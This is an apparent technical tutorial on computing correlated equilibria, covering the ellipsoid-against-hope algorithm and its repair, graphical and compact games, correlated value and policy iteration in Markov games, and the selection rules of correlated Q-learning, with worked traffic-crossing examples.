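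Nau and McCardle, in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* (1990), proved existence independently, and their proof can also be read in terms of betting. A player who chooses $a_i$ over $b_i$ expects to do at least as well with $a_i$, so they should accept a side bet that takes effect only if they play $a_i$, and then pays them what $a_i$ earned minus what $b_i$ would have earned. An outsider takes the other side of these bets and chooses their sizes, which are the weights $y$. A solution to the dual would let the outsider collect at least 1 from the players whatever they did, which is an arbitrage. With the sizes in the table, the outsider collects 2 or 6 when the drivers do the same thing, but pays 3 or 4 when they do not. The duality proof shows that no choice of sizes guarantees the outsider a profit.

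Hart and Schmeidler also used a limiting argument to extend their result to games with infinitely many actions. The proof does not carry over to Markov games, where the constraints at different states depend on one another, as Farina and colleagues explain.

### Running the ellipsoid method on an unsolvable program

With ten players and five actions each, the program for a correlated equilibrium has $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$ variables but only 200 incentive constraints. The dual has 200 unknowns and 9,765,625 constraints. The payoff table would hold almost 98 million numbers, but large games usually have a shorter description. In a polymatrix game, for example, each player plays a two-player game against every other player, uses the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. Ten players form 45 pairs with 50 payoffs each, so 2,250 numbers describe the whole game.

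Papadimitriou and Roughgarden showed how to find an equilibrium from such a description using the ellipsoid method, which searches for a point that satisfies a system of linear inequalities. The method starts with a ball large enough to contain a solution if there is one, and tests its centre. If the centre violates an inequality, any solutions must lie on one side of a cut through the ball, and the method encloses that side in a smaller ellipsoid (a stretched ball). It then tests the new centre. The number of rounds depends on the number of unknowns and the size of the coefficients, but not on the number of inequalities. The method needs only a procedure that finds a violated inequality without checking them all.

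Papadimitriou and Roughgarden run this method on the dual, although they know the dual has no solution. They call this approach "ellipsoid against hope".

1. Take the centre of the current ellipsoid as the switching rates $y$. (If a rate is negative, cut with the constraint that it must be at least 0.)
2. Compute each player's stationary distribution, and let $x$ be the product of these distributions.
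3. Average the dual's constraints with the probabilities in $x$. The left side is 0 at the current $y$, and the right side is −1, so $y$ violates the averaged constraint.
4. Use the averaged constraint as the cut, and store $x$.

After polynomially many rounds, the ellipsoid is too small to contain a solution. By then the algorithm has stored a list of distributions $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(L)}$, under each of which the players act independently, and their cuts together exclude every possible vector of weights $y$. By duality, there are then probabilities $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_L$ for which the mixture $\sum_k \alpha_k x^{(k)}$ satisfies all 200 incentive constraints and is therefore an equilibrium. A second linear program, with only $L$ variables, finds these probabilities. The mediator can pick a number $k$ with probability $\alpha_k$, draw each player's action independently from $x^{(k)}$,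 and pass on the recommendations without ever writing out 9,765,625 probabilities.

The tutorial chapter *Ellipsoid Against Hope* explains the last step as a zero-sum game. One side chooses the weights, and the other chooses a stored draw to refute them. For each choice of weights, some stored draw refutes it, so by the minimax theorem a single mixture of stored draws refutes them all. *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games* (2024) calls the two sides the Deviator and the Correlator.

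Increasing the accuracy of this approach takes little extra computation, because its running time grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden note that learning by repeated play takes a number of rounds that grows as a power of $1/\varepsilon$.

### What the description of the game must supply

Papadimitriou and Roughgarden require two properties of the game. The first is that the number of players and the number of actions per player grow only polynomially with the length of the description. They call this polynomial type, and it keeps the list of incentive constraints short. The second, the polynomial expectation property, is a fast way to compute each player's expected payoff when all players randomise independently. The second linear program needs these averages, because its coefficient for constraint $(i, a_i, b_i)$ and draw $x$ is

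$$x_i(a_i)\,\big(\mathbb{E}_x[u_i(a_i, a_{-i})] - \mathbb{E}_x[u_i(b_i, a_{-i})]\big).$$

Summing over every joint action would take far too long, but the game's structure often allows a shortcut. In the polymatrix game with ten players, a player's expected payoff is the sum of nine expected payoffs from two-player games, for a total of 225 terms. In a congestion game, players choose sets of resources, such as roads, and the delay on each resource depends on how many players use it. The algorithm can add the players one at a time and update the probability of each possible number of users. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden found similar shortcuts for almost every compact class of games they knew of.

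One exception was a variant of the polymatrix game in which each player receives the highest payoff from their two-player games instead of the sum. They left it as an open problem, which Dai (2025) solved in *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games*. For a fixed action of one player, Dai computes the probability that each action of each opponent gives the player their highest payoff. This is the probability that the opponent plays that action, multiplied by the probability, for each other opponent, that the game with them gives a lower payoff. With ten players and five actions each, there are 45 cases for each of the player's own actions.

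Such shortcuts do not always exist. Dai also describes a payoff rule, based on a logical formula, for which computing the expected payoff is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The method may work without the expectation property, though. Dai argues that it would be enough to quickly check whether a given mixture is an equilibrium and, if it is not, find a constraint it violates. In most games, that check involves computing expected payoffs anyway.

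### A flaw in the arithmetic, and its repair

The original algorithm has a flaw that matters when the goal is an exact equilibrium. The ellipsoid method can stop once the volume of its ellipsoid falls below a threshold, which depends on the number of digits needed to write the constraints. The cuts are averages of the dual's constraints, with fractional weights, so they need more digits than the constraints do. A volume small enough to rule out a solution of the dual may therefore be too large to rule out a point that satisfies all the cuts, and if such a point exists, the second linear program has no solution. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden tried to avoid this by rounding, but *Exchangeable equilibria contradict exactness of the Papadimitriou-Roughgarden algorithm* (Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar, 2010) showed that the rounding was not enough.

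Their counterexample is a symmetric game with rational payoffs and three players, each with two actions. Only one of its correlated equilibria is a mixture of independent draws in which all players use the same probabilities, and that equilibrium has irrational probabilities. An algorithm therefore cannot find an exact equilibrium of this game if it outputs rational numbers, mixes independent draws, and treats the players of a symmetric game alike. With a small change, Papadimitriou and Roughgarden's algorithm still finds approximate equilibria in time polynomial in $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. Stein, Parrilo and Ozdaglar later withdrew their paper, but Papadimitriou and Roughgarden acknowledged the flaw in an addendum. Jiang and Leyton-Brown, who repaired the algorithm in *Polynomial-time Computation of Exact Correlated Equilibrium in Compact Games*, believe that the withdrawn paper's technical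 results are correct.

The repair replaces each averaged cut with one of the dual's own constraints. If the weighted gain averages 0 over an independent draw, it must be at least 0 at some joint action, and the constraint for that joint action gives a valid cut. To find the joint action without searching through millions of them, Jiang and Leyton-Brown fix the players' actions one at a time. They compute the average weighted gain conditional on each of the first player's actions, and choose an action for which it is at least 0. One exists because these conditional averages average to at least 0. With that action fixed, they do the same for the second player, and so on. With ten players and five actions each, this takes at most 50 conditional averages.

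In the crossing example, fixing the row driver at "yield" gives an average of $(-2+3)/2 = 0.5$, so the algorithm can keep that choice. For the column driver, "yield" gives −2 and "go" gives 3, so the algorithm chooses "go" and makes the cut from the joint action in which only the column driver goes. The weighted gain for this joint action is twice the row driver's rate from "yield" to "go", plus the column driver's rate from "go" to "yield". This is never negative, so a single cut excludes every choice of rates. In the corresponding equilibrium, the column driver always goes.

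The numbers in the new cuts need no more digits than those in the dual, so the usual threshold works. The algorithm stores joint actions instead of independent draws. Its output is a corner of the polytope and here uses at most 201 of the 9,765,625 joint actions. The symmetric counterexample does not break the repaired algorithm, because the algorithm fixes the players' actions in order and so does not treat the players alike.

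Polynomial time does not make the method practical. Jiang and Leyton-Brown bound the number of rounds by roughly $N^6$ times the logarithm of the largest payoff, where $N$ is the sum of the squared numbers of actions. For ten players with five actions each, $N$ is 250 and $N^6$ is about $2.4 \times 10^{14}$, far more than the number of joint actions. They did not try to make the bound tight, and the true number of rounds may be much smaller. But the guarantee becomes useful only for larger games, and Papadimitriou and Roughgarden list faster algorithms as an open problem.

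### Small programs for games on networks

For some games, we can avoid the ellipsoid method by writing a smaller linear program. In a graphical game, the players are the nodes of a network, and each player's payoff depends only on their own action and those of their neighbours. Suppose ten players stand in a line, and each has five actions. The eight players in the middle each have a payoff table with $5^3 = 125$ entries, and the two at the ends have tables with 25 entries each, so 1,050 numbers describe the game.

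*Correlated Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Kakade, Kearns and colleagues, 2003) observes that a player's incentive constraints involve only the probabilities of joint actions in the player's neighbourhood, meaning the player and their neighbours. The paper's program uses these local probabilities as its unknowns, 1,050 in this example, and has three kinds of constraint.

- **Incentives:** the usual incentive constraints, written in terms of the local probabilities.
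- **Probabilities:** within each neighbourhood, the local probabilities are at least 0 and sum to 1.
- **Consistency:** where two neighbourhoods overlap, they assign the same probabilities to the actions of the players they share.

The solution gives probabilities for each neighbourhood separately, and it is useful only if these can be combined into one distribution over all the players' actions. On a tree (a network without cycles) they always can. The mediator starts with any player and draws the actions of that player and their neighbours. The mediator then moves outwards to each neighbour in turn. That neighbour's action and the action of the player the mediator came from have already been drawn, so the mediator draws the actions of the neighbour's other neighbours conditional on those two. The consistency constraints ensure that these draws match the local probabilities.

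On a network with cycles, there may be no joint distribution over all players that matches the local distributions, even when these are consistent with each other. Suppose five players stand in a ring and each has two actions, 0 and 1. Each player and its two neighbours play either 0, 1, 0 or 1, 0, 1, with equal probability. The distributions for any two neighbourhoods match on the players they share, but no distribution over all five players has these local probabilities, because five players in a ring cannot all differ from both neighbours when there are only two actions.

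On a tree, for every correlated equilibrium, the program has a solution with the same local probabilities and therefore the same payoffs. The program can also maximise any linear function of the payoffs. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden extend this to networks of bounded tree-width, a measure of how close a network is to a tree. They also give a small program for anonymous games, in which a player's payoff depends on their own action and on how many others choose each action, but not on who those others are. With ten players and five actions, that program has 36,751 unknowns.

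### Why the best equilibrium can be much harder to find

In other compact games, an algorithm may find some equilibrium quickly but have no fast way to find the best one. Suppose that we want to maximise the players' total payoff $U(a) = \sum_i u_i(a)$. The dual then minimises a bound $z$, subject to

$$U(a) + \sum_i \sum_{b_i} y_i(a_i,b_i)\,\big[\,u_i(a) - u_i(b_i,a_{-i})\,\big] \;\le\; z \quad \text{for every joint action } a .$$

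At the crossing, this program's solution has weights of 3/4 and $z = 10.5$. To run the ellipsoid method, we must be able to find a violated constraint for any candidate $y$ and $z$. The stationary distributions still make the weighted gains average to 0, which leaves the average of $U$ under the draw. That average can be below $z$ even if $U$ exceeds $z$ at some joint action. When all the weights are 0, the task is to decide whether any joint action has a total payoff above $z$, which is NP-hard in many compact games.

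Papadimitriou and Roughgarden use this difficulty to prove a hardness result for graphical games. They start from a logical formula made of clauses, each of which lists three conditions such as "$v_1$ is true" or "$v_2$ is false". An assignment of truth values satisfies the formula if at least one condition holds in every clause. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard. In their game, each variable has a player who chooses "true" or "false" and always earns 0. Each clause has a player who picks one of its three variables, and earns 1 if that variable's player chose a value that satisfies the clause.

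If some assignment satisfies the formula, there is a joint action in which every clause player earns 1. Nobody can do better, so this joint action is an equilibrium, and its total payoff equals the number of clauses. If no assignment satisfies the formula, no distribution can reach that total. An algorithm for the best correlated equilibrium would therefore decide whether the formula can be satisfied. But finding some equilibrium of this game is easy. Every variable player chooses "true", and each clause player picks a variable that earns 1 if there is one.

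Maximising the total payoff is also NP-hard in polymatrix games and congestion games. Papadimitriou and Roughgarden credit the polymatrix result to von Stengel. All these games have the polynomial expectation property, so the hardness comes from the objective, not from computing expected payoffs.

### Beyond short lists of actions

The requirement of polynomial type excludes many games that unfold over time. In poker, a full strategy specifies what to do in every possible situation, and even ten decisions with two options each give 1,024 strategies. There are then too many incentive constraints to list, as well as too many joint strategies. Huang and von Stengel (2008) adapted the ellipsoid approach to such games, for a version of correlated equilibrium in which players receive each recommendation only when they reach the decision it concerns. *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria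 in Polyhedral Games* (Farina and Pipis, 2024) gives a general framework that does not require polynomial type.

*Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) gives a form of the method that needs two main subroutines. The first checks whether a proposed set of deviations is allowed and returns a cut if it is not. The second takes an allowed set of deviations and returns a joint strategy against which they bring no total gain. The original algorithm uses stationary distributions for the second subroutine.

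Zhang, Anagnostides and colleagues (2025), in *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria at the Frontier of Tractability*, extend the second subroutine to nonlinear deviations. A stationary distribution is a fixed point of the player's switching rule, since applying the rule leaves it unchanged. A fixed point is easy to compute for a linear rule but can be very hard to find for a nonlinear rule $\phi$. Zhang and colleagues instead use a distribution over strategies whose average does not change when $\phi$ is applied to each of them. A simple way to approximate one is to start anywhere, apply $\phi$ repeatedly for $T$ steps, and choose uniformly among the points visited. The changes between steps add up to the last point minus the first, so applying $\phi$ to each point changes the average by an amount proportional to $1/T$. High accuracy would take too many steps, so Zhang and colleagues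 find the distribution with a second ellipsoid method, which runs inside every round of the first. The running time is polynomial in the number of players, the size of the strategy sets, the number of parameters that describe a deviation, and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

These algorithms limit the deviations a player may consider. Allowing all deviations makes the problem much harder, according to *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2026). In one of the paper's results, two players each choose a point in a $d$-dimensional cube, and each player's payoff is a concave quadratic function of their own point. Finding an approximate correlated equilibrium in this setting is PPAD-hard, meaning at least as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium of a general game, for which no fast algorithm is known. The result applies when the allowed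 error shrinks as a power of $1/d$ and the equilibrium mixes only polynomially many joint strategies.

The proof uses a game of imitation based on a given function $f$. The first player tries to match the second player's point, and the second tries to match $f(x)$, where $x$ is the first player's point. An equilibrium of this game yields a finite set of points, each approximately an average of the values of $f$ on the set. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that when the set must be small and the accuracy high, finding such a set is as hard as finding a fixed point of $f$. Without the limit on size, the problem is easy, because repeatedly applying $f$ produces a suitable set of about $1/\varepsilon$ points, where $\varepsilon$ is the allowed error.

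Finding a correlated equilibrium can also become hard when one player's choice restricts what the others may do, as when firms share a limited resource. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding even one correlated equilibrium of such games is PPAD-complete, and so as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. For ordinary sequential games such as poker, Anagnostides and colleagues list the complexity of finding a correlated equilibrium that holds against all deviations as an open problem.

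## How is the program used inside repeated policy improvement?

A one-shot game has fixed payoffs, so a single linear program can solve it. In a Markov game, the value of a joint action also depends on the continuation values, which depend on the policy that the programs are supposed to find. One way to handle this circularity is to guess the values, solve the programs using the guess, and use the resulting policy to correct it.

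### The loop

1. Choose a starting value $V_i(s)$ for every player $i$ and state $s$, for example 0 everywhere.
2. For every state, joint action and player, compute the Q-value $Q_i(s,a)$, with the current values $V_i$ as the continuation values. A state's stage game with these Q-values as payoffs is its augmented stage game.
3. In every state, solve the linear program for a correlated equilibrium of the augmented stage game. Call the solution $\pi(s)$, and write $\pi(a \mid s)$ for the probability it gives to joint action $a$. Together, the solutions form a joint policy $\pi$.
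4. Evaluate $\pi$ to get new values for every player and state.
5. Return to step 2 with the new values, and stop when they no longer change, or hardly change.

The incentive constraints in step 3 have the same form as before, with Q-values in place of payoffs. A game usually has many correlated equilibria, so step 3 also needs a selection rule, such as maximising the sum of the players' expected Q-values. *Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman) treats this rule as a separate input to the algorithm. *Multiagent Value Iteration in Markov Games* (Greenwald, Littman and Zinkevich, 2005) presents the loop next to value iteration for a single decision maker. The main change is that the selection rule replaces the maximum over actions. With one player, the incentive constraints allow only actions with the highest Q-value, so the loop reduces to the single-player method.

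### One update or a full evaluation

There are two common ways to carry out step 4. Correlated value iteration averages the Q-values it has already computed:

$$V_i^{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q_i(s,a) .$$

This is what player $i$ would get if everyone followed $\pi$ for one step and then received the guessed values. Correlated policy iteration instead finds what player $i$ gets if everyone follows $\pi$ forever, by solving the linear equations

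$$V_i(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\Big[\,r_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,V_i(s')\Big] \quad \text{for all } s .$$

The solution is unique because $\gamma < 1$.

Suppose the drivers meet at the crossing every day until they collide, with $\gamma = 0.9$ and a value of 0 after a collision. Value iteration and policy iteration both start from 0 and maximise the total. In the first round, the Q-values are just the one-day payoffs, so the program returns the best one-shot equilibrium, in which both drivers yield with probability 1/2 and each averages 5.25. Value iteration records a value of 5.25. Policy iteration records the value of following this equilibrium every day, which is $5.25/0.1 = 52.5$ because the drivers never collide.

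In the second round of policy iteration, the row driver's Q-values are 53.25 if both yield, 49.25 if only the row driver yields, 54.25 if only the row driver goes, and 0 if they collide. A driver who disobeys "yield" now risks losing 49.25 to gain 1. The constraint for a row driver who hears "yield" loosens from $p_{YY} \le 2p_{YG}$ to $p_{YY} \le 49.25\,p_{YG}$, so the program can recommend that both drivers yield 96 per cent of the time.

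| Round | Value iteration: both yield | Value to each | Policy iteration: both yield | Value to each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 5.250 | 0.500 | 52.500 |
| 2 | 0.771 | 10.381 | 0.961 | 59.415 |
| 3 | 0.850 | 15.118 | 0.965 | 59.478 |
| 4 | 0.886 | 19.436 | 0.965 | 59.479 |

Both loops approach the same limit, about 59.479. Policy iteration comes within 1% of it in the second round, while value iteration takes until the 45th.

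Despite its name, a round of policy improvement can leave every player in a Markov game worse off. Once the Q-values change, the old distribution in a state may violate the incentive constraints, and every distribution that satisfies them may be worse for all players than the old one. With a single decision maker, a round of policy iteration never lowers the value of any state.

The linear programs usually take most of the computing time. With $S$ states, $n$ players and $A$ actions each, building the Q-values takes up to $nS^2A^n$ multiplications, which is 2 million for 100 states and two players with ten actions each. Each round also requires solving 100 linear programs, each with 100 unknowns and 180 incentive constraints. Kandasamy's bound on the work for each program is about 24 million operations, up to a constant factor.

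The single update adds only 20,000 multiplications. A full evaluation takes about 1.4 million, mostly to average the transition probabilities over $\pi$ and to solve the equations by elimination, which takes about $S^3/3$ multiplications. The players' equations have the same coefficients and differ only in the rewards, so one elimination is enough for all players. Policy iteration therefore takes only slightly longer per round here, and it saves time whenever it takes fewer rounds.

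With 10,000 states, elimination alone would take more than $3 \times 10^{11}$ multiplications. At that size, keeping $\pi$ fixed and repeating the single update many times often takes less computation. Zinkevich and colleagues evaluated policies this way in their experiments, using 1,000 repetitions at $\gamma = 0.75$.

### Why checking one step at a time is enough

The program in each state rules out only one kind of deviation, in which a player disobeys now and obeys from then on. But a player in a Markov game can plan to disobey in many states. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) defines a correlated equilibrium of a Markov game as a policy under which no player has a profitable strategy modification. A strategy modification specifies what the player will do after each recommendation in each state and at each time step. Even if we ignore the time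 step, a player with four actions in each of ten states has $4^{40}$ (about $10^{24}$) modifications, while the ten programs have only 120 constraints for that player.

These constraints are enough, by the one-shot deviation principle. Suppose that $\pi$ satisfies the incentive constraints on its own true Q-values in every state, and consider a plan that disobeys only during the first $k$ steps. If the player disobeys at step $k$, they obey forever afterward, and the constraints ensure that such a deviation brings no gain. Obeying at step $k$ instead therefore does not lower the player's value. The new plan disobeys only during the first $k-1$ steps, so we can repeat the argument for step $k-1$ and so on back to the first step. The original plan was therefore no better than obeying throughout.

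Discounting extends this result to plans that disobey forever. At the crossing, daily rewards lie between 0 and 7, so values lie between 0 and 70. If a plan gained 1 in total, the player could follow it for 41 days and then obey. Switching to obedience would reduce the gain by at most $0.9^{41} \cdot 70 \approx 0.93$, so the shortened plan would still be profitable. This contradicts what we have just seen, that no plan that disobeys for only finitely many days is profitable.

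The same fact follows from the theory of a single decision maker. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) explains that a player whose opponents follow a fixed Markov policy faces a Markov decision process, so remembering the history does not help. For a correlated equilibrium, we include the current recommendation in the state of this process. The constraints then ensure that policy iteration, starting from the policy of obeying every recommendation, finds no improvement.

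The argument requires the constraints to hold in every state, including states that obedient players never reach, because a deviation may lead there. It also requires the players to receive their recommendations step by step. *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) uses the same reasoning for history-dependent policies, where checking immediate deviations is enough because obeying is optimal after every history.

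Small violations can add up over time. If a player can gain at most $\delta$ on average by disobeying once, from any state, then disobeying repeatedly can gain at most $\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \dots = \delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\delta$ when $\gamma = 0.99$. This matters for methods that only estimate the one-step gains. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (Lee, Lelli and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network to predict these gains and describes the one-step check as a local approximation of the incentive to deviate.

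### Fixed points are stationary equilibria

If a round leaves every value unchanged, the values satisfy the evaluation equations for $\pi$, whose only solution is the true long-run value of $\pi$. The Q-values in step 2 are therefore the true Q-values of $\pi$. Since $\pi$ satisfies the incentive constraints on these Q-values in every state, it is a stationary correlated equilibrium by the one-shot deviation principle. This holds for both loops. Conversely, every stationary correlated equilibrium is a fixed point for a selection rule that picks it when given its own Q-values.

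A loop may approach a fixed point without ever reaching it. Every round computes rational values, but the limit at the crossing is exactly $(250 + 10\sqrt{814})/9$, which is irrational. Gan and Majumdar point out that solutions of infinite-horizon games may require irrational probabilities, as Shapley had noted earlier.

A Markov game with finitely many states always has a stationary correlated equilibrium, because Fink proved that it has a stationary Nash equilibrium, and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. Greenwald and Zinkevich (2005), in *A Direct Proof of the Existence of Correlated Equilibrium Policies*, mention this argument but prove existence directly with a fixed-point argument. They wanted a proof that would motivate a search algorithm, as Banach's fixed-point theorem motivates value iteration for a single decision maker.

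With a fixed selection rule, each round turns one list of values into another. Brouwer's and Banach's theorems don't guarantee that this map has a fixed point, because selection rules can jump. In the harsher crossing game described earlier, changing one payoff by 0.001 moved a driver's expected payoff from 0 to 1. Such a jump violates the conditions of both theorems, since Brouwer's requires the map to be continuous and Banach's requires it to shrink distances.

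We can avoid choosing a rule by considering all equilibria at once. For a guess $V$, let $F(V)$ be the set of all values that one update could produce using any correlated equilibrium of each state's augmented stage game.

- $F(V)$ is not empty, because every finite game has a correlated equilibrium.
- $F(V)$ is convex, because a mixture of two correlated equilibria is a correlated equilibrium.
- $F$ has a closed graph: if guesses $V^k$ converge to $V$, and values in $F(V^k)$ converge to some limit, that limit lies in $F(V)$. The incentive constraints are weak inequalities, so they still hold in the limit.

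Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then gives a $V$ that belongs to $F(V)$. The equilibria that reproduce $V$ form a stationary correlated equilibrium. But a selection rule may not pick these equilibria, so the loop can lack a fixed point even though an equilibrium exists.

Many models in economics have infinitely many states, such as one for each possible amount of capital. Nowak and Raghavan (1992), in *Existence of Stationary Correlated Equilibria with Symmetric Information for Discounted Stochastic Games*, prove that these equilibria exist for a very general class of state spaces. Their result assumes that the action sets are compact and that the rewards and transition densities are measurable in the state and continuous in the joint action.

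Nowak's *N–Person Stochastic Games* gives the full proof. The proof also starts from a guess $v$ and an auxiliary game in each state, but collects the payoffs of that game's Nash equilibria. These payoffs need not form a convex set, so the proof adds a public signal. At every step, all players see the same random number between 0 and 1, which determines the Nash equilibrium they play. With $m$ players, randomizing among $m+1$ Nash equilibria in each state can produce any average of Nash equilibrium payoffs. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem then gives the fixed point.

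Equilibria with public signals are a restricted kind of correlated equilibrium. In the one-shot crossing game, mixing Nash equilibria with a public signal gives the drivers a total of at most $9\tfrac13$, compared with 10.5 when the mediator can speak to each driver privately. He and Sun (2013), in *Stationary Markov Perfect Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, later proved that stationary equilibria exist under a general condition on the transitions. Their theorem covers several earlier results on correlated equilibria.

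### When to stop

In practice, we stop the loop when the values hardly change. Suppose that the last round of correlated value iteration changed no value by more than $e$. Zinkevich and colleagues state that its policy is then an approximate correlated equilibrium with error

$$\frac{e\,\gamma}{1-\gamma} .$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $e = 0.01$, the error is 0.09.

To see why, suppose we keep the last policy $\pi$ fixed and continue updating the values. The next update changes them by at most $\gamma e$, the one after by at most $\gamma^2 e$, and so on. The true values of $\pi$ are therefore within $\gamma e/(1-\gamma)$ of the last computed values. The same bound applies to what a player gets from the best possible deviation, because obeying was optimal in the last augmented stage games.

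If the last round moved all of a player's values in the same direction, both errors have the same sign and the player can gain at most $e\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. If some values rose and others fell, the errors can have opposite signs, and the safe bound is twice as large. A one-player game shows that the factor of two is sometimes necessary. From state A, the player moves to B or C and gets no reward for that step. Every later step gives a reward of 1 in B and −1 in C. Starting from values of 0, one round gives A, B and C values of 0, 1 and −1, so $e = 1$. Both moves looked equally good in that round, so the rule may have chosen C. With $\gamma = 0.9$, moving to C is worth −9 and moving to B is worth 9, so the player can gain 18 by switching to B, which is twice the smaller bound of 9.

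A sharper bound that covers both cases is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the difference between each player's largest and smallest changes in value, counting decreases as negative. The same bound works for correlated policy iteration, using the change from one evaluation to the next. At the crossing, the fourth evaluation raises the value by about 0.0005 and leaves the wreck state's value at 0, so no driver can gain more than about 0.005 by deviating from the fourth policy. These bounds are useful only if the changes eventually become small, and in some games the loop cycles forever instead.

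### With a finite horizon, one backward pass is enough

If the game ends after $H$ steps, the continuation values don't have to be guessed. Nothing follows the last step, so its continuation values are 0, and its linear programs use only immediate rewards. Their solutions give the continuation values for the step before, and so on back to the first step. This backward pass solves one program for each state and time step, or $HS$ in total. One pass is enough because the values at each step depend only on later steps, which have already been solved. The one-shot deviation principle also applies without discounting, since a player can disobey at most $H$ times.

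The result is usually a nonstationary Markov policy, because the equilibrium in a state depends on how many steps remain. The policy is a correlated equilibrium from every state and time step, whatever the selection rule. Daskalakis and colleagues list the method's polynomial running time as folklore. *A Sharp Analysis of Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* notes that the same pass also works with Nash equilibria, but finding one for each state's game can be PPAD-hard.

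That paper's own algorithm handles games whose rewards and transitions the players must learn. It repeats the backward pass before every episode, deliberately raising the Q-values of joint actions the players have rarely tried. The number of episodes in its guarantee is proportional to the number of joint actions, so it grows exponentially with the number of players.

Starting from values of 0, $H$ rounds of correlated value iteration solve the same programs as backward induction over $H$ steps with the same discount factor. Backward induction keeps the policies from all $H$ rounds and plays them in reverse order, using the policy from round $k$ when $k$ steps remain. Value iteration keeps only the last policy and uses it at every step.

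Backward induction can also give an approximate equilibrium of a discounted game that never ends. Daskalakis and colleagues cut such games off after $\log(1/\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$ steps, because later rewards change values by at most about $\varepsilon$ when values are scaled to lie between −1 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this takes 47 steps.

The cut-off can eliminate good equilibria, though. Gan and Majumdar give an example with $\gamma = 2/3$ in which the game continues only as long as both players cooperate. Mutual cooperation gives each player a reward of 1 per step, so cooperating forever is worth 3, and this is an equilibrium. In any finite version, both players defect in the last step, so they have no reason to cooperate in the step before, and so on back to the first step. Backward induction therefore gives each player 0, however long the horizon. Value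 iteration that starts from 0 also stays at 0. If it starts from 3 instead, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium of the augmented stage game, and selecting it keeps the value at 3. The starting guess can therefore determine which equilibrium the loop finds, which cannot happen with a single decision maker.

### A two-stage example

The choice of equilibrium in a later stage can also change what players do earlier. Suppose two players each choose Enter or Stay. If both enter, they then play the one-shot crossing game. Otherwise, the game ends with the payoffs below. There is no discounting.

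| | Enter | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Enter** | Crossing game | 1, 5 |
| **Stay** | 5, 1 | 2, 2 |

The backward pass solves the crossing game first. If the selection rule maximises the total, each player's expected payoff there is 5.25, so each also gets 5.25 in the augmented first stage when both enter. A player who expects the other to enter gets 5.25 from entering and 5 from staying, so both entering is an equilibrium. Its total of 10.5 is the highest available, so the rule selects it.

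If the rule instead selects the mixed Nash equilibrium at the crossing, entering together is worth $4\tfrac23$ to each player. Staying is then better whatever the other player does, since 5 exceeds $4\tfrac23$ and 2 exceeds 1. The only equilibrium of the first stage is for both to stay, and each gets 2. A drop of less than 0.6 in the value of the second stage therefore reduces each player's payoff by 3.25.

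Both outcomes are equilibria of the whole game. Entering together is an equilibrium only if the crossing game is worth at least 5 to each player, and of the five corners of its polytope, only the one with the highest total payoff gives each player that much. The timing of the recommendations matters too. A player who knew before entering that the mediator would later say "yield" would expect only $4\tfrac23$ from the crossing game and would stay. This is an example of the problem that Anagnostides and colleagues identify when players see their whole plan in advance.

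Both players staying is an equilibrium of the first stage even when the crossing game is worth 5.25 to each player, because a player who enters alone gets 1 instead of 2. A linear program without an objective could return that equilibrium, which gives each player 2.

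## Which equilibrium should be chosen in each state, and what did correlated Q-learning find?

The crossing game has many correlated equilibria, and the two-stage example showed that the choice among them can change what players do earlier. In *Correlated Q-Learning*, Greenwald and Hall (2003) proposed four rules for choosing one. They tested the rules in an algorithm for players who must learn the rewards and transitions from play.

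### Four selection rules

Let $U_i(p) = \sum_a p(a)\,Q_i(s,a)$ be player $i$'s expected Q-value in state $s$ when the mediator draws from $p$. Every selection rule keeps the usual incentive and probability constraints but maximises a different objective.

- **Utilitarian:** maximise the sum $\sum_i U_i(p)$.
- **Egalitarian:** maximise the smallest $U_i(p)$. A minimum is not linear, but one extra unknown $z$ solves the problem: maximise $z$ subject to $U_i(p) \ge z$ for every player $i$.
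- **Republican:** maximise the largest $U_i(p)$. Here $z$ would have to lie below at least one of the $U_i(p)$, and "at least one" is not a linear constraint. The rule instead solves one program per player, each maximising that player's $U_i(p)$, and keeps the solution with the highest value.
- **Libertarian:** solve the same program for each player, but use player $i$'s solution only for the probabilities of player $i$'s own actions. The players then draw their actions independently.

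In the one-shot crossing game, the rules give the following results.

| Rule | What the drivers do | Row, column payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Both yield half the time; each goes alone a quarter of the time | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Egalitarian | The same | 5.25, 5.25 |
| Republican | One driver always goes and the other always yields | 7, 2 or 2, 7 |
| Libertarian | Both always go | 0, 0 |

*Multiagent Learning in Games* (Greenwald, Gondek and colleagues, 2005) uses the same game to illustrate the utilitarian program. The egalitarian rule selects the same equilibrium because no equilibrium has a total payoff above 10.5, so the smaller payoff cannot exceed 5.25. The republican rule produces a tie because both drivers' programs reach 7, so another convention must decide who goes.

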